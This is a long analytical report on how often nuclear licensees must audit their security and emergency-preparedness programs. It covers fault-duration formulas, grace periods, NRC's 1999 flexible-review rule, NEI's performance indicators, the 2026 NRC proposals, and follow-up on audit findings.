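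The share of faults that last a long time might matter more to a regulator than the averages. Under the yearly review, 40% of faults last more than one year and 16% last more than two. Under the independent audit, 55% last more than one year but only 10% last more than two. A regulator who is mostly worried about small faults that do steady damage might prefer the yearly review, while one worried about a fault that stays for years until an intruder finds it should prefer the independent audit.

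All of this assumes that faults arise at random times, but they may not, because the accountable manager usually knows when the auditors are coming. If she updates the training records just before each audit and then lets them lapse, the fault begins right after the auditors leave, and the average wait is close to *T* rather than *T*/2. With a 24-month interval, that adds almost a year. Even small unannounced checks between the scheduled audits would help.

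The formula's other assumption, that successive audits miss faults independently, can fail even without a conflict of interest, because some faults are easier to see than others. Suppose the yearly reviewers catch 90% of one half of the faults and 30% of the other half. Their overall rate is still 60%, but the average fault lasts 20.7 months instead of 14, because reviewers often miss the harder faults several times.

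A conflict of interest makes this worse. Imagine a reviewer who reports every fault in the equipment and none in the procedures, because he wrote the procedures. He also has a detection rate of 60% if six faults in ten are in the equipment. If his plant responded to a bad year by reviewing every three months, the formula would predict that the average fault lasts 3.5 months. Equipment faults would actually last 1.5 months on average. Procedural faults would last until somebody else noticed them, even if he reviewed every week.

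One easy way to make the misses more independent is to change the auditor. If two auditors with different backgrounds alternate, then when one always overlooks a fault, the other has a chance to catch it within two intervals. This works only if their backgrounds do differ, because auditors who trained together, use the same checklist and report to the same manager will tend to miss the same things.

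### Choosing the number

A licensee or regulator that wanted to calculate an interval would have to balance the cost of audits against the harm that faults do while nobody knows about them. Let *C* be the cost of one audit, *f* the number of new faults per month, and *h* the expected harm from one undetected fault per month. Then the total cost per month is

*C*/*T* + *f* × *h* × *T* × (1/*d* − 1/2).

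The first term falls as the interval gets longer and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when

*T* = √[*C* / (*f* × *h* × (1/*d* − 1/2))].

For example, if an audit costs $60,000 and catches nine in ten faults, a new fault appears every two years, and each fault does $5,000 of expected harm per month, the best interval is about 22 months. If faults appeared four times as often, it would be about 11 months. Because of the square root, doubling or halving the interval takes a fourfold change in the audit cost, the fault rate or the harm.

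Nobody can estimate *h* with much confidence for a reactor accident or a stolen radioactive source. If the estimate is wrong by a factor of 100, the interval is wrong by a factor of ten, for example two months instead of nearly two years. This uncertainty is probably one reason most of the intervals in the table are whole numbers of years, which also suit annual budgets. Still, the quantities in the formula are the right ones to argue about, and the existing rules recognizably address each of them.

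The longest allowed time between audits should depend partly on how fast the control can degrade. A concrete barrier will be much the same in two years, but a list of people who may enter a vital area becomes wrong the day someone on it changes jobs. New programs also tend to have more faults than established ones, because nobody has yet tried the procedures under a heavy workload. The reactor security rule therefore requires a review within 12 months of start-up, and the SEMS rule allows two years before the first audit and three between later ones.

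One factor in setting the interval is how much harm a fault can do before anyone notices it. Part 37 divides radioactive material into two categories by quantity. For category 1, the larger quantity, the licensee must detect any attempt at unauthorized removal immediately. For category 2, it only has to verify weekly that the material is still there. Both categories fall under the same yearly program review, so the regulator accounts for the difference in harm through stricter routine checks for category 1, not more frequent audits.

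Besides the fee, an audit takes up the time of the people who run the control, and an offshore audit requires helicopter seats and beds on a platform that may have none to spare. Since the burden of each audit is partly fixed, a short interval suits a small program better if the licensee also narrows the scope, for instance by checking the entry lists every six months and everything else every 24 months.

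Audits can be further apart when other checks happen in between, which explains how a reactor can go two years between security audits. The eCFR text requires the licensee to test each intrusion alarm at least every seven days while it is in use, to test search equipment for operability every day and for performance every week, and to test the communication links with local police daily. If an alarm fails silently at a random moment, a weekly test that works will reveal the failure after three and a half days on average, while a 24-month audit that never missed anything would take an average of a year to reveal it.

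Since the weekly tests are meant to find dead alarms, the auditors need to check whether guards actually do the tests and whether the tests would reveal a failure. A guard who walks past a motion sensor at the same spot each week would not discover that it covers only half the corridor. The rule requires auditors to examine the testing, maintenance and calibration program, and this may be the most valuable part of their visit.

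The same reasoning supports more frequent audits where the licensee can observe less of the work. The NRC wants to keep requiring more frequent audits of contractors' access-authorization programs than of licensees' own, because contractors work outside the licensee's routine processes and are harder to observe. It has also proposed fewer repeat criminal-record checks for licensees that enroll their staff in a government monitoring service. One such service, run by the FBI, sends a notice when new criminal activity appears on an enrolled person's record. This proposal is reasonable because a notice within days is more useful than a check years later, although the service covers only activity reported to the FBI.

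The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's proposal for Part 37, *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026), is more doubtful. It does not list the yearly program review among its changes, but it would remove or cut back many of the checks between reviews. It would require refresher training and coordination with local police every three years instead of every 12 months, unless something significant changed. It would also end the separate program for testing alarms and the weekly verification of category 2 material.

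The agency says it introduced the weekly verification to limit how long an insider could misuse or divert material unnoticed. It now considers the check unnecessary because workers handle many category 2 sources, such as the devices used to X-ray welds, in their daily work and would notice if one went missing. This reasoning is convincing for a device that leaves the store every morning, but less so for a spare source that sits in a locked cabinet for months. The licensee would still have to detect unauthorized entry, but that would not catch an employee who has permission to enter. If nobody else had a reason to open the cabinet, a missing source might go unnoticed until the yearly review.

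The NRC also wants to stop reinvestigating people with access to this material every ten years, because no reinvestigation since 2013 has led a licensee to revoke anyone's access. That is evidence that the reinvestigations are a waste of money, but they might also be too weak to detect problems, or people might behave better because they expect to be reinvestigated. The same uncertainty applies to audits, so anyone who wants to lengthen the interval because recent audits found nothing should first find out whether the auditors would have noticed a fault. One way is to plant a harmless one, such as an expired badge that still appears on an entry list.

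### A due date for each program element

A licensee can spread its audits over the interval so that each program element has its own due date, a practice usually called *rotation*. For physical security, the rule names seven subjects: the program's overall effectiveness, security plans, procedures, cybersecurity, coordination of safety and security work, equipment testing, and the help that police forces have promised. With a 24-month limit, the auditors could take one subject each quarter and keep the eighth quarter free for any work that overruns.

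Rotation gives a small audit team steady work and makes it harder for a manager to prepare the whole department for one inspection week. It also gives auditors a chance to discover a department-wide problem, such as a supervisor backdating records, within about three months instead of 24. But the interval for any single element is still 24 months, so managers should not tell the board that quarterly audits have reduced *T* to three months.

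The usual mistake is to track whether each cycle is complete instead of how long each element has gone without an audit. Suppose the plant audits its procedures in January 2027, at the start of one two-year cycle, and then not until October 2030, near the end of the next. Both cycles are complete, and a chart for the board would show them as complete, but the procedures have gone 45 months without an audit. The reactor security rule prevents this by applying the limit to each element separately. The simplest safeguard is a register with one line per element, giving the date of the last audit, the latest date allowed for the next and the planned date.

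Rotation can also miss faults because they often arise between elements, as with the canceled badge that still opens an inner door. An auditor who examined only the badge software, or only the procedure for canceling badges, might find nothing wrong. It is therefore worth using part of the free quarter to follow one case, such as an employee's departure, through every element it involves.

Two documents can also give the same element different due dates. In 1982 the NRC wrote to every reactor licensee about an *Inconsistency Between Requirements of 10 CFR 50.54(t) and Standard Technical Specifications*. The regulation then required an independent review of emergency preparedness at least every 12 months, which did not match the audit requirements in the technical specifications, the operating conditions attached to a plant's license. An audit register should therefore list every source of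 an obligation, including license conditions and contracts, and use the earliest date.

### When the clock starts, and what happens if the audit is late

An audit can take months, so the starting point of the interval matters. Suppose auditors arrive on March 1, leave on April 30 and sign their report on June 15. A licensee that counts 24 months from the signature to the next arrival gains an extra three and a half months, and can do so every cycle. The SEMS rule avoids this by counting from the start of one audit to the start of the next. Most of the other texts in the table don't specify which dates to count from. The safest choice is to count from start to start and set a separate deadline for the report, so that an audit that begins on time can't drag on.

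An "annual" requirement can also allow much more than 12 months between audits. FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms, has required most of them to test their money-laundering controls annually "on a calendar-year basis", so a firm could test in January of one year and December of the next, almost 24 months apart. Part 37 may have a similar gap. According to the text on CustomsMobile, it requires the program review "at least annually", but for yearly tests of security equipment it adds "not to exceed 12 months". A licensee could argue that the difference in wording is deliberate, but it would be wiser to keep program reviews within 12 months of each other.

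A *grace period* is extra time in which an audit still counts as on time. The NRC's fitness-for-duty rules provide one by setting "nominal" intervals, which a licensee may shorten or lengthen by up to 25%. An audit with a nominal 24-month interval can therefore be up to six months late. The access-authorization rules also use "nominal" for some duties, including the yearly refresher training in CustomsMobile's *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*.

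The fitness-for-duty version works because the next audit is due no later than one normal interval after the old due date, however late the last audit was. If an audit due in March 2027 takes place in September, the following one is still due in March 2029, so a licensee gains nothing in the long run by being late. If the interval restarted from the late audit, a licensee could use the full six months every time and turn a 24-month interval into a 30-month one. In the earlier example, faults under the independent auditor would then last 18.3 months on average instead of 14.7.

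If due dates are fixed, a licensee could audit six months early, keep the original due date for the next audit, and then use its six months of grace. Two audits with a nominal interval of 24 months would then be 36 months apart. The definition of "nominal" can be read to forbid this, because it limits the period as well as the due date, but the licensee's own procedure should explicitly cap the time between actual audits.

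The NRC once had such a cap for equipment tests. Reactor technical specifications generally let operators exceed a test interval by up to 25%, counted from the last test. Older versions also limited the combined length of any three consecutive intervals to 3.25 times the normal interval, which stopped a plant from using the full extension every time. In 1989 the agency let licensees drop that limit, partly because it could force them to run a test when the reactor was in an unsuitable state. That concern is reasonable for a valve test that requires a shutdown, but it applies much less to an audit, which rarely disturbs the plant and which managers have more reason to put off.

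The reactor security rule allows no grace period beyond 24 months, so a licensee that schedules its audits for the final month will be in breach if one auditor falls ill. Scheduling them for month 21 leaves some room and adds only one audit over 14 years, making eight instead of seven. If an element does become overdue, the auditors should examine it as soon as they can, record the reason for the delay and keep the next audit on its original date. The executive who oversees the auditors, not the accountable manager, should decide whether to postpone an audit.

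Delaying an audit can also mean losing evidence. Along with the 36-month audit interval for access authorization, the NRC has proposed cutting how long licensees must keep some of the program's records from five years to three, which would make the two periods equal. An auditor who came four months late might then find that the licensee had lawfully destroyed the oldest files from the period under audit, and nobody could establish whether it had properly vetted the people in those files.

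## Letting performance, change and risk set the date

Under a fixed maximum interval, an emergency program that fails its drills has the same review deadline as one that passes them. In the 1990s Virginia Power, a utility with nuclear plants, petitioned the NRC to let licensees use measured performance to decide when to review a program. The resulting 1999 rule still governs reviews of emergency plans. In 2026 the NRC proposed removing the fixed limit altogether for reviews of reactor security.

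### The 1999 rule

Before 1999, independent reviewers had to examine a reactor's emergency program, security program and safeguards contingency plan (the plan for responding to an attack or theft) at least once every 12 months. The NRC published two petitions from Virginia Power in spring 1994, proposed a rule in July 1997 and in March 1999 issued the final rule, which granted the company's requests with some conditions.

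The 1997 version would have moved every licensee to a new system. The NRC then realized that some plants had no performance indicators and would have to develop them. That would count as a *backfit*, meaning a new requirement on an existing plant, and the agency would have had to justify it with a formal analysis. It avoided the analysis by making the new system optional. A licensee can therefore choose between two schedules:

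- **Yearly:** review every program element at intervals of no more than 12 months.
- **Flexible:** review when performance indicators show a need, and as soon as reasonably practicable after a change in personnel, procedures, equipment or facilities that could harm the program, but no more than 12 months after the change. Every element still needs a review at least every 24 months.

A *performance indicator* is a number the licensee tracks to see how well a program is working. The NRC's examples for emergency preparedness included the share of drill objectives that staff met and how promptly they completed corrective actions. For security, they included false-alarm rates and the number of times someone wrongly received unescorted access. An indicator can't trigger a review until somebody decides what level is acceptable. The NRC allowed licensees to base that level on past results, industry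 norms, design limits or their own goals.

When a change that the licensee recognizes as risky causes a fault, the longest wait for a review is 12 months under both the flexible and yearly schedules. The flexible schedule doubles that wait to 24 months only for faults that no indicator reveals and that don't follow such a change. Whether it is safe enough depends mostly on how many of those faults there are.

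Ten organizations commented on the proposed rule, and only the State of Illinois opposed it. Illinois argued that yearly reviews were not an excessive burden, especially since state and local agencies had to certify every year that their own emergency planning met federal criteria. It also thought that a plan had too many complex parts to all stay current with a review every 24 months. The NRC replied that poor indicator results, or a change in "licensee personnel, procedures, equipment, or facilities", could require more frequent reviews of the affected parts.

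This reply only partly answers the objection. Suppose a county hospital that agreed to treat contaminated workers closes its decontamination room. Nothing about the licensee has changed, and a drill in which nobody goes to the hospital would not reveal the problem. Under the flexible schedule, the emergency plan could be wrong about the hospital for two years.

Several other commenters wanted fewer requirements. One considered any maximum interval unnecessary, and another wanted to abolish the audits. A third argued that testing aimed at demonstrated weaknesses was much better than auditing on a schedule, but did not object to the 24-month limit.

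Commenters also asked what counted as a "significant change", the phrase in the proposed rule. The NRC replaced it with any change that "potentially could adversely affect" the program, which is probably broader. But NRC staff did not intend to cite a licensee for a good-faith judgment about whether a change needed a review, unless the licensee's actions were clearly unreasonable. They expected to classify even those violations at the least serious of the agency's four formal levels, unless they were willful.

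The savings were modest. At about $15,000 per review, a licensee on the yearly schedule spent $30,000 a year on reviews of its emergency and security programs. Reviewing each program every two years instead would save up to $15,000 a year per licensee, or about $1.1 million a year across the industry. The NRC estimated that reviews prompted by changes would cost about $5,000 a year, so a licensee that needed them every year would lose a third of its savings.

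### Turning performance into a due date

The NRC left licensees to define their own indicators. It had asked for suggestions, but only one commenter proposed specific ones. Twenty years later the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's policy organization, wrote a common method for emergency preparedness in *Implementing a 24-Month Frequency for Emergency Preparedness Program Reviews* (2019). This report describes the September 2019 draft. NEI issued the final version that November, so a licensee should check the draft's thresholds against it.

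Under this method, a licensee calculates three indicators every quarter:

| Indicator | What it measures | Result that triggers a review | Basis for the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drill and exercise performance | How often key staff correctly classify an emergency, recommend protective action and notify the authorities | Below 94% | 90% plus 0.4 of the remaining 10 points |
| Emergency response organization | How many of the key emergency staff have taken part in drills, exercises or similar experience | Below 90% | 80% plus half of the remaining 20 points |
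| Facility and equipment readiness | Reports to the NRC of an unplanned loss of emergency assessment or off-site communications | Two or more in a quarter | No calculation given |

Licensees already report drill performance and staff participation to the NRC, which treats performance below 90% or participation below 80% as outside the normal range. NEI set its thresholds higher so that reviewers would step in before results fell that far. It calls the extra margins reasonable but does not explain why one is 40% of the remaining distance to 100% and the other is 50%. Once a result crosses a threshold, independent reviewers should finish examining the affected part of the program within six months, separately or as part of a scheduled review.

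NEI decided against an indicator for cooperation with state and local governments because it thought a number was a poor way to judge something qualitative. Instead, the licensee observes a drill or exercise 9 to 15 months after the last full review. The scenario must include a general emergency, the most serious class, and a decision by the authorities on how to protect the public. Alternatively, the licensee can repeat the assessment from the full review 11 to 13 months after that review.

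In the last part of the method, NEI asks whether a change would prevent the plant from performing a function under any of six federal planning standards. These six, of 16 in total, cover staffing, emergency classification, notifications, facilities and equipment, accident assessment, and protection of the public.

NEI's test for changes is much narrower than the rule. Suppose a plant replaces its automatic system for calling in emergency staff with a list of phone numbers, and calling everyone now takes twice as long. The change could clearly harm preparedness, so the rule requires a review. But supervisors can still reach the staff, so NEI's test doesn't require one. A change that made it impossible to call them in would probably breach a separate rule, which requires licensees to maintain the effectiveness of their emergency plans, so at a plant that obeys that rule, NEI's test should almost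 never trigger a review. A licensee would do better to use the regulation's wording.

### A drill score of 93% in month nine

Suppose a plant finishes a full review of its emergency program in month 0. NEI's manual for calculating the drill score has long used results from the previous eight quarters. Over that period, the plant's staff have had 100 scored opportunities to classify an emergency, notify the authorities or recommend protective action. At the end of month 6, the record contains five misses, for a score of 95%. By the end of month 9, two late calls to the county have raised the misses to seven and lowered the score to 93%.

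The score is now below NEI's 94% threshold, so a review of the affected area is due by month 15. It is still above 90%, so the NRC does not yet treat the plant's performance as abnormal. The reviewers look at how staff classify emergencies and notify the authorities, and at the training, procedures and equipment involved. For example, they would check whether the same shift team made both late calls, or whether the notification form takes too long to fill in. They can leave first aid and decontamination until the full review in month 24.

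If the plant had reviewed its program every 24 months without indicators, the review might have come nine months after the triggered deadline. On the yearly schedule, it would have come by month 12, three months before that deadline. If a licensee always uses the full six months, a triggered review comes sooner than a yearly one only when the score crosses the threshold at the end of the first or fifth quarter. A licensee that doesn't want the flexible schedule to slow its response should aim to finish triggered reviews within about three months.

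Averaging over eight quarters can cause a longer delay. Suppose a plant has scored 98% for years, and its staff's success rate drops to 90% just after a full review. With the same number of opportunities each quarter, the average falls by one point a quarter. It drops below 94% after five quarters, so the triggered review is due in month 21, only three months before the scheduled one. If the success rate had dropped to 80%, the average would have fallen below 94% after two quarters, and the review would be due in month 12. The indicator therefore responds well to a collapse but slowly to a moderate decline. Judging each quarter separately would reveal a decline sooner but cause more false alarms, because a single quarter contains few results.

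Chance affects the score even with two years of results. If the 100 opportunities are independent, a plant whose staff get 96% right in the long run has about an 11% chance of scoring below 94%. A plant whose staff get 90% right has about a 12% chance of scoring 94% or better. Lowering the threshold to avoid false alarms would be a mistake, because one unnecessary focused review does little harm compared with missing a real decline.

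### What indicators leave out

The accountable manager's staff usually run the drills and collect the data, and she may also have chosen the indicators. This gives her some control over whether reviewers come early. She could schedule easier scenarios or let experienced teams take most of the scored opportunities. The equipment indicator counts the licensee's own reports, so a plant that reports every failure will trigger more reviews than one that finds reasons not to report them.

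A licensee can limit this problem by putting the auditors in charge of the indicators and thresholds. They should calculate a sample of the scores from the original drill records and treat missing data as a reason for a review. The NRC said in 1999 it would look at the indicators licensees chose and use that experience to decide whether to write more guidance.

Security is harder to measure than emergency preparedness. One commenter warned in 1999 that security indicators would be difficult to manage and that the industry would find it extremely difficult to agree on them, since some plants tracked them differently or not at all. Even with better data, a low false-alarm rate would show only that the alarms perform well in ordinary use, whereas an intruder will look for a route that has no alarm.

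Cooperation with local authorities is another weak point. The NRC's 1999 list of possible indicators included a "measure of state and local interface" but didn't suggest how to calculate it. NEI was probably right to replace it with observation, but it set a low standard. The licensee fails only if it gives the authorities late or inaccurate information *and* this leads them to choose protective measures that don't match actual conditions.

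Suppose that during a drill the plant reports a wind change 40 minutes late, but the county's emergency manager has already checked the forecast and moved the evacuation zone. By NEI's standard, the cooperation was adequate, even though it worked only because the manager made up for the plant's mistake. The observer should still record the late report as a weakness and ask the county how the drill went. NEI's draft does not require the observer to be independent of the emergency program, so a cautious licensee would send one of its auditors.

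Indicators are still useful, and most licensees already collected them in some form in 1999. A plant can use them on either schedule, so the main advantage of yearly reviews is catching faults that the indicators miss. If auditors find every fault in what they review, those faults last six months on average with yearly reviews and 12 months with reviews every two years. By the NRC's figures, halving that time cost about $7,500 a year for each program. This is very little for a nuclear plant, and Illinois had a good case for spending it, at least on the parts of the plan that depend on outsiders.

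### What the NRC accepted in 2025

In September 2025 the agency updated its guidance on complying with the emergency-planning rules. NRC's *Emergency Response Planning and Preparedness for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2025) includes a method that the staff accept for justifying a 24-month interval. According to the Federal Register notice (2025), the guide "clarifies the continued use" of the November 2019 version of NEI's white paper. A licensee that follows NEI's method should therefore have little trouble defending the interval to an inspector.

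The guide is not binding, and a licensee may use another method if it shows that the method complies with the regulations. It could, for example, keep NEI's thresholds and combine them with the regulation's broader test for changes. This would require a few more reviews but remove the most doubtful part of NEI's method.

The NRC also defines the interval between emergency-plan reviews. Twelve months means 365 days and 24 months means 730, counted from the end of one review to the end of the next. A review ends only when the licensee issues the report. For a 24-month interval, if the last review ended on June 15, 2025, the licensee must issue the next report by June 15, 2027, even if the reviewers finished their interviews in April. This stops a licensee from leaving a finished review in draft for months.

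A limit on the time between audit reports does not limit the time between two examinations of the same element. Reviewers might check the training records at the start of one four-month review and at the end of the next. Almost 28 months could then pass between the checks, although the two reports were 730 days apart. The audit register therefore needs both the report date and the date each element was examined.

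### The 2026 proposals

Even licensees on the flexible schedule have a 24-month limit. In June the NRC (2026) proposed removing it from the reactor security rule. Under the proposed 73.55(m), a licensee would review each element "at a frequency commensurate with the importance or significance to safety of plant operations". The proposal would also remove the 12-month deadlines that now follow start-up and risky changes, and the fixed period for reviewing safeguards contingency plans.

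The independence requirement would remain almost unchanged. As in the framework for new reactor designs that the NRC finished in March, self-assessments would be a separate duty, and licensees would no longer have to send the report to named levels of management.

The new wording ties the review interval to an element's importance, while the 1999 rule used measured performance and recent changes. An element that a licensee considered unimportant could get worse for years before a review came due. The proposal requires reviews to be frequent enough for "timely identification" of vulnerabilities, and licensees would have to track failures and prevent them from recurring. But it doesn't specify an interval in months, and no particular result or change would require a licensee to hold a review early.

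Licensees would have to keep review reports for only three years. If one of them reviewed an element every four years, an inspector who arrived in the fourth year might find no report to read.

Under the same proposal, sites other than power reactors that hold moderate quantities of enriched uranium or plutonium would have to review every element of their security at least every 24 months, and more often if indicators suggested it. They would also have to do a review within 12 months of starting the program or making a risky change. The proposal does not require independent reviewers at these sites, though it does at reactors, where it sets no deadline for reviews. It is hard to see why both requirements should not apply to both kinds of site.

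For access authorization, the NRC would keep fixed limits but lengthen them, from 24 to 36 months for licensees' own programs and from 12 to 24 for contractors'. The agency reasons that licensees would still have to review their programs periodically and its inspectors would still oversee them. If auditors catch nine faults in ten, then by the earlier formula a fault in a licensee's program would last 22 months on average, up from 14.7. For contractors, the average would double to 14.7 months.

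Longer intervals are easier to justify when other checks remain frequent, but the NRC would relax many of those at the same time. Licensees that join a government monitoring service could re-approve their vital-area entry lists every six months instead of every 31 days. Plants would hold two tactical response drills a year instead of four, and each guard would take part in a full mock attack once every three years instead of every year. The NRC is also cutting its own security inspection procedures from 11 to 6. Each change might be reasonable on its own, but together they remove many chances to notice a fault before the auditors arrive.

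The agency estimates that the whole security proposal would save about $45 million to $52 million a year. Less frequent program reviews can't account for much of that. The 1999 figures imply about 73 licensees, each spending roughly $7,500 a year on security reviews at the 24-month interval. Abolishing those reviews would have saved about $550,000 a year. Even if prices have tripled since then, the saving would be less than 4% of the agency's estimate.

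The NRC seems to share at least one concern about this approach. It asked commenters whether requirements it had relaxed because of existing plants' good record should also be relaxed for new plants, which have no record. Its examples were drills, drug testing and fatigue reports, but the question matters just as much for audits. A new plant has little performance data, and its managers have had less time to learn which elements matter most. A new plant is therefore probably the worst place to drop the requirement for a review within 12 months of start-up.

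The NRC had apparently not issued a final rule by early October. If it published one on November 23, the deadline in the presidential order, the rule would take effect 30 days later under the proposed timetable, and licensees would have to comply by May 22, 2027.

The companion proposal on reactor licensing is less clear about audits. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would create new licensing pathways for emergency preparedness and remove "prescriptive language of lesser safety significance". Its summary of major changes does not mention the review intervals in 50.54(t), but the full proposal runs to more than 550 pages, according to Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026). A licensee should keep using the current intervals until it has read the final text of 50.54(t).

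The companion proposal would also add a voluntary Appendix T, which applicants that meet certain conditions could use instead of the quality-assurance criteria in Appendix B. Appendix T would let them match the strictness of quality requirements to each piece of equipment's contribution to safety. Before choosing it, an applicant should compare what each appendix requires of auditors.

### Fixed limits and risk-based timing

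Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reported that NRC Chairman Ho Nieh defended the licensing proposal by saying it "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". For audits, the best version of this argument is that a maximum interval tends to become the usual one. A licensee that must audit everything within 24 months will often audit everything every 24 months, examining concrete barriers as often as entry lists. With risk-based timing, its auditors could check the lists every six months and the barriers every five years.

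Reactors also differ more than they used to. Under the security proposal, some plants could become exempt from nearly all of 73.55 by showing that no attack they must plan for would cause a dangerous release, even if guards and operators did nothing. Others might come close to meeting that test, and it would make little sense to audit them exactly like large, older reactors.

The main argument for a fixed limit is that it works when nobody suspects a problem. Indicators cover only what someone thought to measure, and a licensee can misjudge the importance of an element for the same reason that its control is weak. If the security manager believes that nobody could clone a badge, she will probably give badge checks a low priority, which would delay the audit that might prove her wrong.

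A fixed limit is also easier to enforce. An inspector can show that a review is overdue by comparing two dates. If the rule only requires a "commensurate" frequency, the inspector has to show that the licensee misjudged how important the element was. The NRC promised in 1999 to be lenient about these judgments, and if it kept that promise, it would rarely cite anyone over them.

A rule can base audit timing on risk and still set a maximum interval. High risk and poor performance are good reasons to audit sooner, but good performance is a weaker reason to remove the maximum, because the licensees with the worst judgment need it most. If 24 months is too short for concrete barriers, the NRC could set a longer maximum for them and keep 24 months for everything else.

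Experience under the 1999 rule might help settle how much a shorter limit helps. Since then, licensees have been able to choose between yearly and flexible reviews of their emergency programs, so the NRC could compare how long faults had existed when reviewers found them under each schedule. The comparison would be imperfect because better-run plants may be more likely to choose the flexible schedule, but it would still be useful to know whether yearly reviewers found important faults that the indicators had missed.

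If the NRC removes the limit for security reviews, a licensee can set its own. It might allow 12 months for entry lists and badges, 24 for procedures and equipment testing, and just under 36 for fixed barriers. Someone outside the security department should approve these intervals, and the audit file should contain the reasons. The licensee could bring an audit forward after poor results or risky changes, but should not postpone one because of good results. Keeping every interval under 36 months would also mean the previous report is still on file when the next audit begins.

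## Following up findings and enforcing the requirement

Suppose reviewers of a nuclear plant's emergency program find that the plant's agreement with the county hospital expired in March, and that the hospital has since turned its decontamination room into a storeroom. An ambulance would still take an injured, contaminated worker there. The reviewers have done their job once they report this, but workers are no safer until someone makes a new arrangement and confirms that it works.

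Paragraph 50.54(t)(2) of the NRC's reactor rules requires the licensee to document the results of a review and any recommendations, report them to corporate and plant management, and keep them for five years. It sets no grades, owners or deadlines for individual findings. Plants handle those through a *corrective action program*, in which staff record problems, assign them to someone and track the repairs.

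### From the audit report to a working fix

The rules on radioactive materials are a better guide than 50.54(t) for wording a finding. A security review report under Part 37 must identify the harmful condition, its cause and, where appropriate, the corrective action, according to the copy on CustomsMobile (2013). At the hospital, the condition is the expired agreement and the missing room. The cause might be that the coordinator who renewed agreements retired and nobody took over the job. If the finding left out the cause, the plant would probably renew the hospital's agreement and then let the ambulance service's expire.

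The grade of a finding determines how fast people must act and who hears about it. The quality-assurance criteria in Appendix B use two grades. A licensee must promptly correct any *condition adverse to quality*, such as a defect or malfunction. If the condition is significant, the licensee must also find the cause, prevent a repeat and report to management. The criteria cover safety equipment, not hospital agreements, but the distinction is useful for both. One practical test is what would happen if somebody needed the control tonight. The hospital finding would get a high grade, and a misspelled street name in the same agreement would get a low one. The cost of the repair should not affect the grade, though it may affect the deadline.

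Each finding needs one named owner with the authority to fix it, in this case the emergency-preparedness manager. She might have a week to arrange a temporary alternative with another hospital and 90 days to sign a permanent agreement. If she needs longer, someone above her should approve the extension. The register should still show the original date, so that a finding she has postponed six times doesn't look on schedule.

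She may also disagree with the finding, perhaps because she thinks the hospital could decontaminate people in a tent, the grade is too high, or a cheaper remedy would do. She should choose the remedy, because she has to run it. The auditor should hear her evidence and then decide how to state the facts and grade the finding in the report. If she still refuses to act, the dispute should go to the plant manager within a fixed time, say ten working days, and then to the corporate executive who received the report, with both positions in writing. The IIA's 2024 standards give heads of audit a similar route, ending at the board. Senior managers may accept a weakness, but they cannot accept a breach of the regulations on the NRC's behalf.

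It is tempting to close a finding as soon as the paperwork is complete. The earlier formula for how long a fault lasts stops when an audit catches it, so it does not show what this shortcut costs. Suppose the repair takes *r* months and works with probability *q*. If nobody checks, a failed repair stays in place until a later audit catches it, on average *T*/*d* months after the first. The fault's expected life after its discovery is then

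*r* + [(1 − *q*)/*q*] × *T*/*d* months.

Suppose audits occur every 24 months and catch nine faults in ten, repairs take three months, and one repair in five fails. The average time from discovering a fault to fixing it is then 9.7 months. If someone tests every repair three months after its completion, and the test always reveals a failure, the average drops to 4.5 months. Auditing every 12 months instead of 24 would cut the average time before discovery by about seven months, but it would double the number of audits, whereas testing a repair might take an afternoon. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones.

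The test has to be able to reveal a failure. NRC's *Maintenance of Emergency Preparedness* (2016), an inspection procedure that the agency replaced this summer, warned inspectors that one successful drill does not necessarily prove that a correction worked, and that one repeated mistake does not automatically prove that it failed. If a team notifies the county on time in 80% of drills and retraining changes nothing, it still has an 80% chance of succeeding in the next drill. It would need 11 successes in a row before the chance of such a run fell below 10%. An auditor could check the mechanism more quickly by visiting the hospital at night, asking the staff on duty what they would do with a contaminated patient, and looking at the room. This is not self-review as long as the auditor didn't design the new arrangement.

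With a 24-month interval and five years of retention, a licensee should always have at least two emergency-plan reports on file, so an inspector can see whether a finding has recurred. Licensees keep security reviews for only three years, so there may be only one on file. Neither retention period covers the auditors' working papers (their interview notes and samples). A general rule on reactor records in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) says licensees must keep required records with no stated retention period until the license ends, but 50.54(t) does not require working papers. A licensee should still keep them as long as the report, along with the evidence that each repair worked, because without them nobody can tell whether the audit was thorough enough.

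### How an inspector finds a bad audit

Licensees don't have to send their emergency-plan reviews to the NRC, so its inspectors ask for them. The current procedure, NRC's *Maintenance of Emergency Preparedness* (2026), took effect on July 1. It allows 9 to 11 hours every two years for six subjects, which is less than two hours each:

- corrective-action records
- agreements with outside organizations
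- audits
- emergency equipment
- performance indicators
- the licensee's handling of reports from the Federal Emergency Management Agency

Before the inspection, the inspector can request a copy of the 50.54(t) report issued since the last inspection, the titles of related corrective actions, the indicator data and a list of changes to outside agreements. The hospital's agreement might not be on that list, because it expired without being changed. But the procedure tells inspectors to verify that agreements remain in effect, so a careful inspector would ask for the agreements themselves.

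A late audit is the easiest breach to prove, since the inspector only needs the dates of two consecutive reports. An incomplete audit takes more work to prove because the inspector has to compare the report with each element of the program. Lack of independence is the hardest to detect, because the standard request does not include the auditors' job histories, and a report can name a reviewer without showing that she wrote the procedure she reviewed. The inspector may ask for more documents, but has to suspect a problem first.

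The 2016 version gave inspectors more direction on audits. They had to determine whether the audit schedule was consistent with the regulations and recent program changes. At plants on the flexible schedule, they also had to review the indicators the licensee used to decide when a review was due. Under the new version, inspectors evaluate whether audits are adequate and comply with the regulations, with a focus on state and local organizations. They can still cite a late review, but they no longer have a separate instruction to look for one.

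The 2016 version also had inspectors choose some completed corrective actions and compare the closure documents with the actual work. They could also inspect an area because it had no corrective actions, since that might mean nobody was looking critically. The 2026 version concentrates on whether the licensee recorded weaknesses and gave them the right priority, although inspectors still judge corrective actions for emergency equipment. According to an NRC change notice (2026), some guidance has moved to a new attachment in the parent procedure, so a check that no longer appears in the 2026 version may still apply.

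Inspectors now check the accuracy of the three indicators that plants report to the NRC, for example by comparing a sample of drill attendance records with the reported participation. This also helps enforce the review schedule, because under NEI's method the same indicators determine whether a review must come early. A licensee that inflates them could be hiding both a poor result and the need for an early review.

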